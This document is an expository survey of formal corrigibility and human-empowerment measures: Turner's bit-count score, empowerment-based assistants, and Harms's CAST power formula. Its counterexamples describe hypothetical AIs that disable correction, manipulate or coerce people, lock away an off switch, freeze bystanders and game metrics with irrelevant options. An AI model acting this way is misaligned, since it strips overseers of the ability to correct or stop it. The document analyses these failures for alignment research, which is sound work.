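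Requiring obedience only in catastrophic circumstances could reduce how much performance an AI gives up for safety. Thorstad points to agents built on Thornley's proposal, which choose at random between shorter and longer runs even when the longer run would achieve far more. But the AI would then have to recognize catastrophic circumstances. If it wrongly believes that its plan is harmless, it will treat the order to stop as optional, which is when people most need the order to work.

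## Counting the ways a human can change the AI's policy

Carey and Everitt's conditions concern only the request to shut down. People may also want to change what a running AI does, and some AIs allow more such changes than others. Alex Turner developed a way to measure this in 2020 and published it in 2021 in *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility*. His score is roughly the number of different policies that people could get the AI to adopt, expressed in bits.

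He starts from a world with three states, A, B and C. The AI begins in B and has ten time steps. It can move left, move right, do nothing or choose an action called "disable", which prevents people from correcting it. If it chooses "disable" first, it can move freely among the three states until the end. After any other first action, people replace its policy with one that heads for A, and its own choices no longer affect what happens.

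An AI that cares only about where it ends up will usually disable correction. If A is worth 2 to it, B 5 and C 8, accepting the new policy leads to A and disabling correction leads to C. It has a reason to disable correction unless it values A at least as much as B and C.

With one fixed correction, the AI is either corrigible to the new policy or not, depending on whether it immediately chooses "disable". Turner wanted a finer scale, on which an AI that people can send to either A or B counts as more corrigible than one they can send only to A.

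### The game and the formula

Turner treats the human and the AI as two players whose policies can change during play. Each step has three parts:

1. Both players choose actions according to their current policies.
2. A transition function, T, gives the probability of each possible next state, based on the present state and both actions.
3. A policy-modification function, f, determines each player's policy for the next step.

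For the AI, the third part is

π_AI(t+1) = f(π_AI(t), s, a_H, a_AI)

where π_AI is its policy, s is the present state, and a_H and a_AI are the two actions. The human's policy changes by the same rule, so the AI's actions can also alter how she behaves. Neither player controls T or f. They are facts about the environment, such as the fact that typing new code into a terminal changes the program. Turner does not assume that either player is trying to maximize anything.

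The score of the AI's policy at time t, looking ahead to a later time n, is

max over p of I(π_H(t); π_AI(n)), given s and π_AI(t)

Here, I is mutual information and p is a probability distribution over the policies the human could think of and follow. Taking the maximum over p makes the score a channel capacity, so it doesn't depend on which of these policies she tends to follow. Turner borrowed this idea from Salge and colleagues' research on empowerment.

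If each human policy leads to exactly one AI policy, the score is log₂ of the number of AI policies that the human can bring about. An AI that people can send to A, B or C scores log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and one that they can send to A or B scores 1 bit. An AI that disables correction scores zero. The AI in the original example also scores zero if it accepts correction, because people then always send it to A, so its later policy does not depend on anything about them. It would score 1 bit only if people could also leave its old policy in place.

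The formula compares policies and does not use actions directly. If an AI always goes left or right as instructed, one bit of information passes from the human's actions to the AI's. The AI still scores zero if following such instructions was its policy all along and nobody can replace that policy. Turner intends this, and gives the example of an AI that jumps left whenever the human does. But this is awkward for stop buttons, because an AI programmed from the start to halt when someone presses a button does not change its policy when it halts. It gets credit only if whoever writes down the game describes the press as installing a new policy.

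The score also depends on the AI's surroundings. An AI on a spacecraft beyond radio range scores zero, however willing it is to accept correction. If the human can alter only one bit of the policy per turn, the score after ten turns cannot exceed 10 bits. In some environments the AI has no way to prevent correction, so even a hostile policy gets a good score. The same AI also scores higher with cleverer people, because they can think of more ways to change it. This measure is therefore useful for comparing two AIs only if they face the same people in the same situation.

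### Painting the walls

Turner's worked example is a room with blue walls that the human and the AI can each paint red or blue. On the first turn, only the AI's action counts. After that, the human can try to paint the walls a colour, insist on a colour, or use a terminal to give the AI any policy she likes. The AI has five kinds of action:

- It can do nothing.
- It can switch the terminal off or on, with effect from the next turn.
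- It can persuade her to choose a colour. This overrides an attempt to paint the walls, but has no effect if she insists.
- It can manipulate her, with an adjustable chance of success. Success settles the colour whatever she does, and cancels any change she was making to the AI's policy.
- It can force a colour, which works like manipulation that always succeeds.

For example, suppose the human is certain to enter one of eight policies, all different from the AI's current one, and keeps entering the same one until it takes effect. If her first attempt always works, the score is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If manipulation blocks half of all attempts, the score after one attempt is 1.5 bits.

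| What the AI does | Score after one attempt | Score after ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Persuades her every turn | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Manipulates her every turn, with a 50% chance of success | 1.5 bits | 2.997 bits |
| Manipulates her every turn, with a 90% chance of success | 0.3 bits | 1.95 bits |
| Forces a colour every turn | 0 | 0 |
| Switches the terminal off on the first turn | 0 | 0 |

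Turner concludes that an AI is less corrigible the more it manipulates, and the first column shows this. In the second column, moderate manipulation carries almost no penalty, because the human needs only one successful attempt in ten. The penalty therefore depends on n. tailcalled pointed out that using the formula as an objective requires either fixing n or adding up the scores for every n. With a fixed n, the AI could accept any policy in time for the measurement and arrange for its old policy to return a minute later.

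Persuasion does not lower the count, because the human can presumably ignore it if she tries. By persuasion, Turner means giving people true and unfiltered information. Manipulation, as in his non-obstruction test, leads people to the same choice whatever they want. The rules of the painted-room example include this distinction. One commenter objected that someone then has to define manipulation, which is easy in a toy example, but that in the real world the AI could use any trick the definition missed. Soares and colleagues had rejected penalties for deception on the same grounds.

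Ordinary goals rarely lead to a good score in this example. If the AI's reward depends only on the state of the room, its best policy is almost always to force the preferred colour, which scores zero. Turner thought that only indifference-type methods seemed to let a corrigible policy be optimal.

### Corrections that arrive too late or come out wrong

Turner found several of the counterexamples himself. In the most extreme, the human tells the AI how she wants its policy to change, and the AI kills her and then makes the change. The AI scores well because its policy at time n depends on hers at time t in the way the formula requires. The formula doesn't account for whether the correction harms her or whether she can make another.

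Adding up scores from successive starting times would also count the human's later corrections, so killing the human would lower the total. tailcalled raised this option for a different reason. Real people remember things and change their behaviour, which can look to the AI like a change of policy, so it's unclear why only the starting policy should count. But a sum lets the AI make up for blocking corrections at one time by accepting more at another. An AI that locks people out for nine hours and accepts 20 bits of correction in the tenth scores twice as high as one that accepts 1 bit in each of the ten hours. tailcalled didn't think either option was great.

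Turner also considers an AI that installs the opposite of the policy the human asks for. It scores as well as an obedient one, because mutual information doesn't measure whether the human gets what she wanted. Turner notes that the AI can do this only if the policy-modification function allows it, and neither player controls that function.

He also asks whether an AI could manipulate people into changing its policy in different ways. Suppose it frightens cautious people into choosing one setting and flatters confident people into choosing another. Its later policy then depends on which kind of person it dealt with. This can contribute up to 1 bit to the score, even if neither kind would have chosen their setting without interference. Manipulation lowers the score only when it makes people's choices more alike or blocks them at random.

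### Changes that never matter

A policy specifies an action for every state, including states that will never occur. Turner saw that an AI could steer people toward changing only the actions for those states. He thought the problem would disappear if the human could enter any AI policy, because limiting her to some policies would then lower the score.

Steering the human away from the decisions the AI will actually face would lower its score, but perhaps not by much. Suppose the AI will face three yes-or-no decisions in practice, and its policy also covers 1,000 others in situations that will never arise. If a human can set all of them, the AI scores 1,003 bits. If the AI steers her away from the three real decisions, it still scores 1,000. And if the terminal can carry only 100 bits, the AI can fill it with changes that make no difference without lowering its score at all.

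tailcalled argued that an AI trying to maximize the score would have a positive reason to do this. A change that really matters might stop the AI from looking for further ways to let people change it, so it would offer the irrelevant changes first. tailcalled also doubted that anyone could control an AI through a quantity defined on its policy, because a policy is so far removed from its effects.

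### Human policies that nobody would follow

Two more of tailcalled's counterexamples rely on the maximum over human policies. In one, the AI locks a person in a room with a computer that gives complete control over the AI's policy but requires a password. The person only has to type the password to gain enormous influence, so the AI scores very well.

Suppose the password is a six-digit code that she doesn't know. If she guesses at random, she has a one-in-a-million chance of getting in on the first try, and we can learn almost nothing about what she wanted from the AI's later policy. But the maximum allows p to put all its weight on versions of her that happen to type the right code and then enter different policies. Turner's restriction to policies she could think of is meant to exclude such cases, but she could think of typing the right code as easily as any other. The restriction would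 have to reflect what she knows as well as what she can do, and tailcalled thought it very hard to say which human policies are reasonable.

In the other case, the AI promises to do whatever people ask if they first enter its torture chamber. Nobody would accept, but the maximum can again put all its weight on people who do. tailcalled expected an AI maximizing the score to favour such terms, because they give it the highest corrigibility score while making it unlikely that anyone will interfere with it.

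Replacing the maximum with people's actual behaviour would exclude both cases, but a contented person who never wants to change the AI would then give it a score of zero, and the AI could raise its score by making her erratic. Another commenter suggested still measuring what people could do, but treating accessibility as a matter of degree. The accessibility of a policy would be 1 divided by the expected cost of finding it and switching to it. At five seconds per guess, a six-digit code takes about a month of continuous typing on average, so the locked computer would count for little, and entering a torture chamber would count for less. This measure would also account for manipulation that makes some choices harder to reach without removing them, and for the effort of correcting the AI, which Turner's formula leaves out.

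Turner did not dispute tailcalled's points, since he meant the formula to capture only one "shard" of corrigibility. He warns in the post that the quantity is hard to measure, that even the highest score doesn't guarantee the kinds of corrigibility people want, and that it is "definitely not safe for a smart AI to optimize against". The last warning covers an AI that seeks out torture chambers and useless settings. But the formula can still mislead people who use it only as a measure, because the score of the AI with the locked room would lead them to conclude wrongly that it was easy to correct.

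### Why the changes need weights

The commenter who proposed the cost of access also raised an objection that applies even if nobody maximizes the score. An AI's policy can be bad in many more ways than it can be good. Suppose that, in some real situation, 10³⁰ policies are good and 10⁵⁰ are bad. An AI that lets people install any good policy but no bad one scores about 100 bits, while an AI that lets them install any bad policy but no good one scores about 166.

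Offering both kinds of policy doesn't help much either. If people can install every policy of either kind, and the AI then removes all the good ones, its score falls by about 10⁻²⁰ of a bit. Adding a yes-or-no setting that affects nothing would raise its score by a whole bit. An AI maximizing the score would make that trade, and a person comparing AIs by score would prefer one that had made it to one that hadn't.

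Changing n or improving the list of accessible human policies would not fix this, because the bad policies may be just as easy to install as the good ones. People like the results of some policies more than others, but a count of bits gives every distinguishable policy equal weight. The commenter therefore called for weights that reflect which changes people care about, based on human utility, how likely people are to want each change, or both.

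Such weights would change how drinks machines score when their users are equally likely to want coffee, tea or juice. Counting the options gives 1.58 bits to a machine that lets users choose any of the three, and 9.97 bits to one that offers 1,000 undrinkable liquids. If the score is instead the average value of what users get, where the drink they want is worth 1 and anything else 0, the first machine scores 1 and the second 0. A machine that always serves the wrong drink scores 1.58 bits by the count but 0 by average value. A machine locked with a code that nobody can find also scores 0 by average value.

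In exchange, the designers must specify what people might want and how likely each wish is, which counting bits had let them avoid. Anyone using Turner's non-obstruction test must make a similar judgement when choosing the set of goals to protect. The commenter thought avoiding this judgement was itself a substantive assumption, since it amounts to treating people as indifferent about many things they care about strongly. The commenter also thought non-obstruction captured those concerns much better, and was unsure whether any adapted version of the bit count would add anything useful to it.

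## Measuring how much human actions influence outcomes

The score in *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility* counts the ways people can change an AI's policy. Turner adapted it from an older measure, which counts the ways an agent's actions can change its surroundings. Researchers first used the older measure to motivate artificial agents to keep control over their surroundings. Later they applied it to people, as a goal for AI assistants. An assistant that doesn't know what somebody wants can still try to keep as many outcomes as possible within that person's reach. The researchers did not propose this goal as a definition of corrigibility, but an AI that tries to give people more influence over the future seems to have less reason to lock them out of its controls.

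### Channel capacity

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the measure in 2005 under the name "empowerment". For a person in state s who is about to take T actions, it is the channel capacity

C(s) = max over p of I(A₁, …, A_T; S_T), given s

where A₁ to A_T are her actions, S_T is the state after the last one, and p is a probability distribution over the sequences of actions she could take. If each sequence leads to one definite state, the capacity is log₂ of the number of different final states.

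For example, a person in a corridor can step left, step right or stay where she is. She can end up in three places, so her capacity is 1.58 bits. A box on one side of her reduces it to 1 bit, and boxes on both sides reduce it to zero. An assistant that maximizes her capacity will therefore move the boxes even if it doesn't know where she wants to go. Capacity also falls to zero if the floor is so slippery that she slides in a random direction whatever she does.

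*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) came closest to applying the measure to shutdown. In one of its simulations, a safety mechanism turns a robot off whenever it is too close to a person. A robot that maximizes the capacity of its own actions keeps away from her, since it can do nothing once it is off. Salge and Polani also calculated the capacity from her movements to what the robot senses. This capacity is high in a ring around her, where she can stop the robot by stepping toward it or let it run by stepping away, so a robot that maximizes it stays where she can switch it off.

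As with Turner's score, a robot could score just as well by doing the opposite of what the person wanted. Salge and Polani also warn that the result depends on how far ahead the robot looks. A robot with a short horizon might shield someone from a bullet, but it would see only a loss in a rule that restricts people now for their long-term benefit.

### Assistants that maximize human influence

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, added the person's capacity to an assistant's ordinary reward:

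R = R_original + c × C(s)

Here c sets the weight of her influence. Calculating capacity exactly takes too long for an assistant that learns while people are using it, so Du and colleagues used two substitutes for it. In a small grid, they simulated 1,000 random sequences of moves and took the logarithm of the number of distinct end states. In a continuous world, where almost no two end states are identical, they simulated ten sequences and measured the variance of the end states.

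In the grid, a simulated person had heavy blocks on all four sides. With the capacity-based assistant, the person reached the goal in all 100 trials, in 4.8 steps on average. An assistant that tried to infer the goal was faster, at 2.6 steps, when its two candidate goals included the right one. When the right goal was missing from its list, the person succeeded in only 55% of trials, because the assistant sometimes moved a block onto the goal.

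Du and colleagues then had 20 people play Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, with an AI copilot that could not see the landing site. The players landed in 33% of attempts when the copilot's reward included the variance bonus and 17% when it did not. They also reported somewhat more control over the craft with the bonus, but this difference was not statistically significant.

The bonus helped only at a low weight. When the weight was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. Landing ends the flight, so the craft can no longer reach a variety of positions, and a copilot that mainly maximizes this variety has an incentive to prevent landing. This is a counterexample to the formula as a corrigibility objective, because the copilot takes control away from the player to preserve her measured influence.

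Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replaced the best possible use of a person's actions with her actual behaviour. They call the result effective empowerment:

E = expected value of Σ γᵗ I(a_t; s⁺ | s_t)

Here a_t is her action at step t, s⁺ is the state a random number of steps later, and γ is the weight on later steps. The assistant can estimate this from experience, without a model of everything she might have done.

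Myers and colleagues prove that, over a long enough horizon, high effective empowerment guarantees the human a minimum average reward. They assume that she chooses better actions more often, that she can eventually reach every state, and that her possible goals are spread evenly over all states.

In a harder version of the block grid, with five or more blocks, their assistant earned more reward than the one from *AvE*, which did worse than an assistant acting at random. In one kitchen of the cooking game Overcooked, their assistant scored 91 points, compared with 69 for the random assistant and 5 for the one from *AvE*. These tests all used simulated people.

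Using a person's actual behaviour may reward the assistant for making someone with fixed habits less predictable, a problem that also arose with Turner's formula. Myers and colleagues themselves warn that some of a person's goals may narrow their options. For example, a family with a child has fewer choices of holiday, but Myers and colleagues do not want an assistant to stop people from having children for that reason.

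### Influence taken from bystanders

These formulas measure only one person's influence. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested how helping one person affects another in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. They generated five-by-five grids with walls, movable boxes, a simulated user, a simulated bystander and an assistant trained to help the user. The user and the bystander each earned a point for reaching a goal square, and a new goal then appeared elsewhere.

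Yang and colleagues measured a person's influence at a given moment by estimating how many bits her next move reveals about her position three steps later, if everyone otherwise moves at random. They added up these values over an episode, giving later ones less weight. An assistant disempowers the bystander if her total is lower than with an assistant that acts at random. The table gives the share of layouts in which this happened, out of 100 layouts for each level of ability.

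| What the assistant can do | Trained to maximize the user's influence | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | **27%** | **96%** |

The percentages show how often the bystander lost influence, but not how much. In the worst layouts, the losses were severe. One assistant moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there for the rest of the episode. Another left her trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there. A third froze her whenever she tried to move near the user.

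Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant freezes the bystander because her movements interfere with the user's progress. The influence-maximizing assistant already assumes she moves at random, so it gains less by stopping her. The random assistant in the comparison presumably also freezes her sometimes, which makes the 96% more striking.

Yang and colleagues also tried maximizing the sum of the user's and the bystander's influence, in 110 layouts where each person had to fetch a key before entering the goal. The original influence-maximizing assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. Maximizing the sum increased the bystander's influence in 52% of those 106 and did not change it significantly in the rest, but the user earned significantly less reward. Yang and colleagues had no principled way to choose how much weight to give each person's influence, and with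 many bystanders the assistant would have to know what each of them could do.

These results show that the score for one person can be high even when other people are unable to act, including anyone who notices a fault and tries to switch the assistant off. They don't show that the assistant is incorrigible toward its own user, since it could freeze bystanders and still accept every correction from her.

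### A board of useless switches

Even for a single person, channel capacity can favour influence that is no use to that person. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves this with roughly the following example. A person stands in a hall with doors to four rooms and wants to get into one of them. The hall also contains a board of seven switches that have no bearing on anything she might want. She has three turns, and the AI can make either the doors or the switches work, but not both.

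If the switches work, she can flip one of the seven or do nothing on each of three turns, but she can't get into any room. She has 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or log₂ 512 = 9 bits. If the doors work, she can enter one of four rooms on the first, second or third turn, or stay in the hall throughout. She can always get into the room she wants, but she has only 13 possible histories, or about 3.70 bits. An AI that maximizes her capacity therefore turns on the switches and locks the doors. If one of the rooms contains the AI's off switch, locking the doors also keeps her from using it.

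With m switches, N rooms and T turns, the board gives T log₂(m + 1) bits and the doors give log₂(NT + 1). The board always gives more if m is at least N + 1, and the difference has no upper limit. In this example, even two switches would be enough, since they allow 27 histories.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count whole histories, whereas the original formula counts final states, but both rank the board above the person. After three turns, the board can be in 64 states and the person in five places, so their final-state scores are 6 bits and 2.3 bits. The count of end states that Du and colleagues used in their grid would also favour the board.

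Effective empowerment is harder to inflate here because it depends on what she does. If she keeps trying the locked doors, her actions have no effect and the board scores zero. If she gives up and flips switches at random, her actual influence rises to 9 bits. The guarantee Myers and colleagues prove does not cover this case because it assumes people are as likely to care about the arrangement of the switches as about anything else.

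### Swapped requests

The second counterexample concerns information about goals rather than channel capacity. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define goal revelation as the mutual information between a person's goal and everything that happens afterwards, which is the number of bits an observer would learn about the goal by watching those events.

Suppose a drinks machine has buttons for tea and coffee, and a user is equally likely to want either. The machine serves the right drink 90% of the time and otherwise serves nothing. Whenever a drink arrives, an observer learns which drink the user wanted, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits. Then somebody swaps the wiring, so the machine serves coffee to people who want tea and tea to people who want coffee, still 90% of the time. Goal revelation is still 0.9 bits for an observer who knows about the swap, but the user's chance of getting the drink she wants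 has fallen from 90% to zero.

Turner's AI that installs the opposite of the requested policy keeps its score for the same reason. Reddy, Levine and Dragan had also noticed in 2022 that scrambling the keys of an interface does not change how much information a keypress gives about the next state. They tried to fix this by rewarding interfaces that people use consistently, assuming that a confusing interface makes their commands more erratic.

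The example assumes that the user keeps pressing the button for the drink she wants. With two buttons, she would probably soon learn to press the other one. She would have more trouble with hundreds of scrambled options, or with results that appear only after it is too late to change her request.

### How the measures are related

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that these quantities always come in the same order:

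floor from success ≤ goal revelation ≤ actual influence ≤ channel capacity

Actual influence is the information that the human's actions send into the world while she pursues her goals. It can't exceed the capacity, because the capacity is the maximum over every way she could behave. Goal revelation can't exceed her actual influence, because her goal affects the world only through her actions.

The floor comes from how often she succeeds. If she usually gets what she wants, an observer who guesses that she wanted what she got will usually be right, so the outcome must carry some information about her goal. Suppose there are N equally likely goals, no outcome satisfies two of them, and she attains each with probability c, which is at least 1/N. The floor is then

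log₂ N − h(1 − c) − (1 − c) log₂(N − 1)

where h(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x). The table applies this to both counterexamples, assuming that the drinks machine's user can only press one of the two buttons.

| What works | Chance of success | Floor | Goal revelation | Actual influence | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | **9** |
| Doors | **100%** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3.70 |
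| Drinks machine | **90%** | 0.53 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Drinks machine, swapped | 0% | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A high success rate guarantees that the other three quantities are reasonably high, but a high value of any one of them does not guarantee success. Heitzig and Potham therefore base their goal-attainment power on the chance of success. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, do not claim that any of these measures is a safe objective by itself.

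They also simulated how well the measures agree in situations not designed to separate them. They generated 1,000 random environments, each with 50 states. In every state, a person chose one of eight actions, which led to one of five outcomes with random probabilities. Each outcome was also a possible goal, so there were no useless switches, and nobody had swapped anything.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared the rankings of the 50 states with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. On average, τ was 0.75 between capacity and goal revelation, 0.62 between goal revelation and the floor, and 0.58 between capacity and the floor. The top-ranked state was the same for capacity and goal revelation in 57.8% of environments, and for goal revelation and the floor in 41.8%. Two random choices among 50 states would agree only 2% of the time, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues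 understate this agreement when they compare it to a coin flip. The measures agree fairly well under these favourable conditions, though less so with more actions and outcomes.

For deployed systems, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a second floor that people can estimate from records of past use. It requires only the share of users who attain their goal, P, and the average number of possible goals that an outcome satisfies, K:

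P log₂(P / (K/N)) + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P) / (1 − K/N))

They recommend it only for monitoring, because training a system on its own measurement would corrupt the measurement. For the drinks machine, K is 0.9 with either wiring, but the formula gives a higher value when the buttons are swapped (0.86 bits) than when the machine works properly (0.65 bits). Monitoring therefore also requires checking that P is above K/N, the rate at which outcomes would satisfy users' goals by chance.

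## Expected principal utility over sampled values: how Harms built the formula

Max Harms's formula measures influence in utility rather than bits. It compares how well things turn out for a person when she acts on her own values with how well they turn out when she acts on some other set of values. A count of bits doesn't depend on whether people get what they want, so a drinks machine with swapped buttons would score the same as one that works.

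Harms is a colleague of Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but he developed the formula independently. *0. CAST* (Harms, 2024) presents it as part of a larger plan called "corrigibility as singular target" (CAST), which is to make corrigibility the AI's only goal. For example, the AI would make paperclips only because its principal asked for them. If it also wanted paperclips for their own sake, it would have a reason to resist any correction that meant fewer of them. Harms thinks the 2015 work went wrong by treating shutdown as a separate property to balance against an ordinary goal. He compares this to growing an animal's organs one at a time and stitching them together.

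### From a verbal definition to a diagram

In Harms's definition, an AI is corrigible if it robustly acts to give its principal the power to freely fix flaws in the AI's structure, thoughts and actions, including the consequences of those actions. It particularly avoids creating problems that the principal did not foresee. "Freely" excludes an AI that secretly controls the person correcting it. "Robustly" means that the AI behaves acceptably even when it is damaged or mistaken. For example, a robust factory for spacecraft parts that is sabotaged makes good parts more slowly or stops and reports the fault, but never ships defective parts.

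Harms first tried to capture this with a points scheme for the three-step shutdown game. Among other terms, it gave the AI 100 points for following the principal's commands and deducted 200 for manipulating her. But almost any action has a tiny chance of changing what a person values, so a strict rule against manipulation would deduct 200 points whatever the AI did. He therefore looked for a single graded quantity, starting with the principal's power. Turner's bit count had also treated corrigibility as a kind of human power, but only over the AI's policy, while Harms wanted to measure power over outcomes in general.

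His model has four variables:

- X, the environment, is everything that can affect the principal's values, such as her genes, any brainwashing and the AI's policy.
- V, her values, is a value function.
- A is the action she deliberately takes.
- D, the domain, is the part of the world under consideration, such as her diet.

The environment can affect the other three variables. The principal's values affect her actions, which affect the domain. Her values can also affect the domain directly, because her body language may reveal what she wants regardless of what she chooses to do. Harms assumes that no environment rules out any value function, and that a person with any given values has at least a tiny chance of taking any action. These assumptions make it possible to ask what she would do in the same circumstances if she valued something else.

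### Local power

Local power is a person's power in one environment x, judged by one value function v. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Draw a second value function, v′, from a fixed distribution Q.
2. Draw an action a from P(A | x, v), which describes how someone with values v would act in x. Then draw an outcome d from P(D | x, v′, a).
3. Draw another action a′ from P(A | x, v′), and an outcome d′ from P(D | x, v′, a′).
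4. Judge both outcomes by v, and average over all the draws:

localPower(x, v) = E[v(d)] − E[v(d′)]

P stands for the best available beliefs about how the world works, which may be the AI's own. The two outcomes differ only in whether the person's action comes from v, the values used to judge the outcomes, or from v′. Everything else about her follows v′ in both.

Before settling on this arrangement, Harms tried a simpler one that compared the principal acting with the principal doing nothing. He gave it up because it would reward an AI that watches a woman's body language, waits for her to do anything, and then arranges the world to suit her. Suppose servants bring Queen Alice her favourite food, worth 80 to her, as soon as she says a word, and bring nothing, worth 0, if she stays silent. Comparing speech with silence gives her 80 points of power. But she would get the same dinner if she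 ordered something else or told the servants to go away, so her choice of words has no effect.

In Harms's formula, the order comes from v and the body language from v′. Servants who ignore orders therefore serve the favourite food of v′ in both cases, so the difference is zero.

### Queen Alice's dinner

Harms works through the example with three foods. Alice values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50, on a scale from −100 to 100. She orders her favourite food 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. Her servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time and each of the other two foods 15% of the time.

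She gets pizza if she orders it and the servants comply, or if she orders something else and they bring pizza by mistake. The probability is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.645. Cake and broccoli each arrive with a probability of 0.1775, so her expected utility is

0.645 × 80 + 0.1775 × 10 − 0.1775 × 50 = 44.5

For the second term, Harms uses a simple Q that gives each food a random whole number from −100 to 100. Each food is then equally likely to be the favourite under v′, to be ordered and to arrive. Under Alice's own values, this random dinner is worth (80 + 10 − 50) / 3 on average, or about 13.3. Her local power is therefore 44.5 − 13.3, or about 31.

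If the servants always bring what she orders, her expected utility rises to 0.9 × 80 + 0.05 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 70, and her local power rises to about 57. The table adds Harms's mind-reading servants and two other cases.

| What the servants do | Her action follows v | Her action follows v′ | Local power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring her order 70% of the time | 44.5 | 13.3 | 31.2 |
| Always bring her order | 70 | 13.3 | **56.7** |
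| Read her body language and ignore her order | 13.3 | 13.3 | 0 |
| Force her to order pizza, then bring it | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Always bring something she did not order | −15 | 13.3 | −28.3 |

The fourth row covers the case raised by a commenter, who asked why the AI wouldn't push people into asking for whatever is easiest to provide. Harms replied that once an action stops depending on values, both terms are equal and the power is gone. The servants in the last row get a negative score, although they could score highly on a count of bits.

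The mind-reading servants are the hardest case to accept, because the real Alice gets pizza every night. Another commenter took corrigibility to mean roughly that the AI does what its principal wants. Harms disagreed, because an AI that is confident it knows her wishes better than she does won't stop when she tells it to, since stopping would be a poor way to satisfy those wishes. The formula doesn't count good results that don't depend on what she does.

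It also handles two counterexamples to Turner's score, the password-locked computer and the torture chamber. Harms draws actions from what someone with the given values would actually do, and such a person would hardly ever guess the password or enter the chamber.

### Why the values come from a fixed distribution

The natural choice for Q, the real probabilities of what Alice values, can make her power zero even with perfect servants. If everyone knows she values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50, then v′ is always the same as v, and the two terms are equal.

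An AI maximizing this version could raise the score by changing Alice's tastes so that she is equally likely to have any of the six value functions that assign 80, 10 and −50 to the three foods. If her servants are reliable, her power would rise from zero to 56.7, even though they serve her no better. Where power is negative, the AI would instead have an incentive to make her values more predictable. Bit counts based on people's actual behaviour have the same weakness.

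Harms therefore specifies Q in advance and lets nothing in the environment change it, so scrambling Alice's tastes no longer affects the score through Q. There are infinitely many value functions, so he can't use a uniform distribution in general. Instead he weights them by simplicity, making a value function more likely the less information it takes to describe. He calls this choice somewhat arbitrary.

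A drawback is that the weights in Q reflect only how simple a value function is, so a wish for every switch on a wall to point upward might count for more than a parent's hopes for her children. One critic of Turner's bit count wanted weights that reflect which changes people care about. With Q, the designers don't have to work out what people want, but the AI may spend effort providing for wishes that nobody has.

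All the value functions share the same limits, here −100 and 100, because otherwise those with larger numbers would dominate the average. Harms doesn't stretch each one to fill the range, since that would make Alice's favourite dinner worth 100 and her least favourite −100, as though she cared only about food.

The environment also has to stay fixed while the values vary. Suppose the AI tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the AI makes Alice love cake and serves her cake, and if it lands tails, it does the same with broccoli. Alice's love of cake is then evidence that the coin landed heads and that cake is coming. A calculation that averaged over both outcomes could mistake this correlation for Alice getting what she values through her own influence. If x includes the result of the toss, and the coin landed heads, cake arrives whatever values the formula samples, so Alice has no power. Utility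 indifference went wrong in a similar way in the 2015 coin-toss example.

### From power to corrigibility

Power in an environment is the average of local power over the value functions in Q:

power(x) = E[localPower(x, v)], with v drawn from Q

With the simple Q from the dinner example, this is about 23.5 for the unreliable servants and 42.7 for the reliable ones. Both are lower than Alice's own figures because her preferences are stronger than average.

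Harms then scores the AI's policy, π, by comparing it with the null policy, π₀, under which the AI does nothing:

empowerment(π) = E[power(x) | π] − E[power(x) | π₀]

Each expectation averages over the environments that may arise under the policy. If an AI trains the servants to be reliable, and they would otherwise have stayed unreliable, its empowerment is 42.7 − 23.5 = 19.2. Other researchers use "empowerment" to mean channel capacity, which is a different quantity.

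On its own, Harms's empowerment gives the AI no reason to leave people's values alone. An operation that made Alice give much clearer orders would raise the score even if it also replaced everything she cared about. Harms needed a penalty for this, and used a measure called sim, which runs from 1 when two probability distributions are identical down towards 0 as they cease to overlap. The full formula is

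corrigibility(π) = empowerment(π) × sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀))

The second factor compares the values she is likely to have under the AI's policy with those she would likely have if the AI did nothing. It uses the real distribution P because the aim is to protect her actual values.

One way to calculate sim is exp(−KL), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Suppose Alice would be equally likely to prefer pizza or cake if the AI did nothing, but the AI's training programme makes it 90% likely that she prefers pizza. The divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37, so sim is about 0.69. The AI's score falls from 19.2 to about 13.3.

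Harms multiplied the factors because he had no way of saying how many units of empowerment should offset a given change in values. With a product, a good score requires both factors to be high. The power under the null policy is the same for every policy, so subtracting it wouldn't affect which policy scores highest if the AI maximized empowerment alone, but it does once the result is multiplied by another factor. Oddly, changing the principal's values improves a negative score by bringing it closer to zero, but an AI can always avoid a negative score by doing nothing.

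### The three-step shutdown game

In the shutdown game, the AI acts, the principal responds, and the AI acts again. Harms treats the AI's policy as a first action plus a table listing a second action for every combination of the principal's values and action. The AI may therefore know exactly what she wants.

Suppose Q contains only two value functions, which are equally likely. One assigns 100 to a shutdown and 0 to paperclips, and the other does the reverse. The principal's action normally shows which one she has.

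| Policy | Her action follows v | Her action follows v′ | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for her decision and obey | 100 | 50 | **50** |
| Shut down at once | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Disable the button and make paperclips | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Frighten her into pressing the button, then obey | 50 | 50 | 0 |
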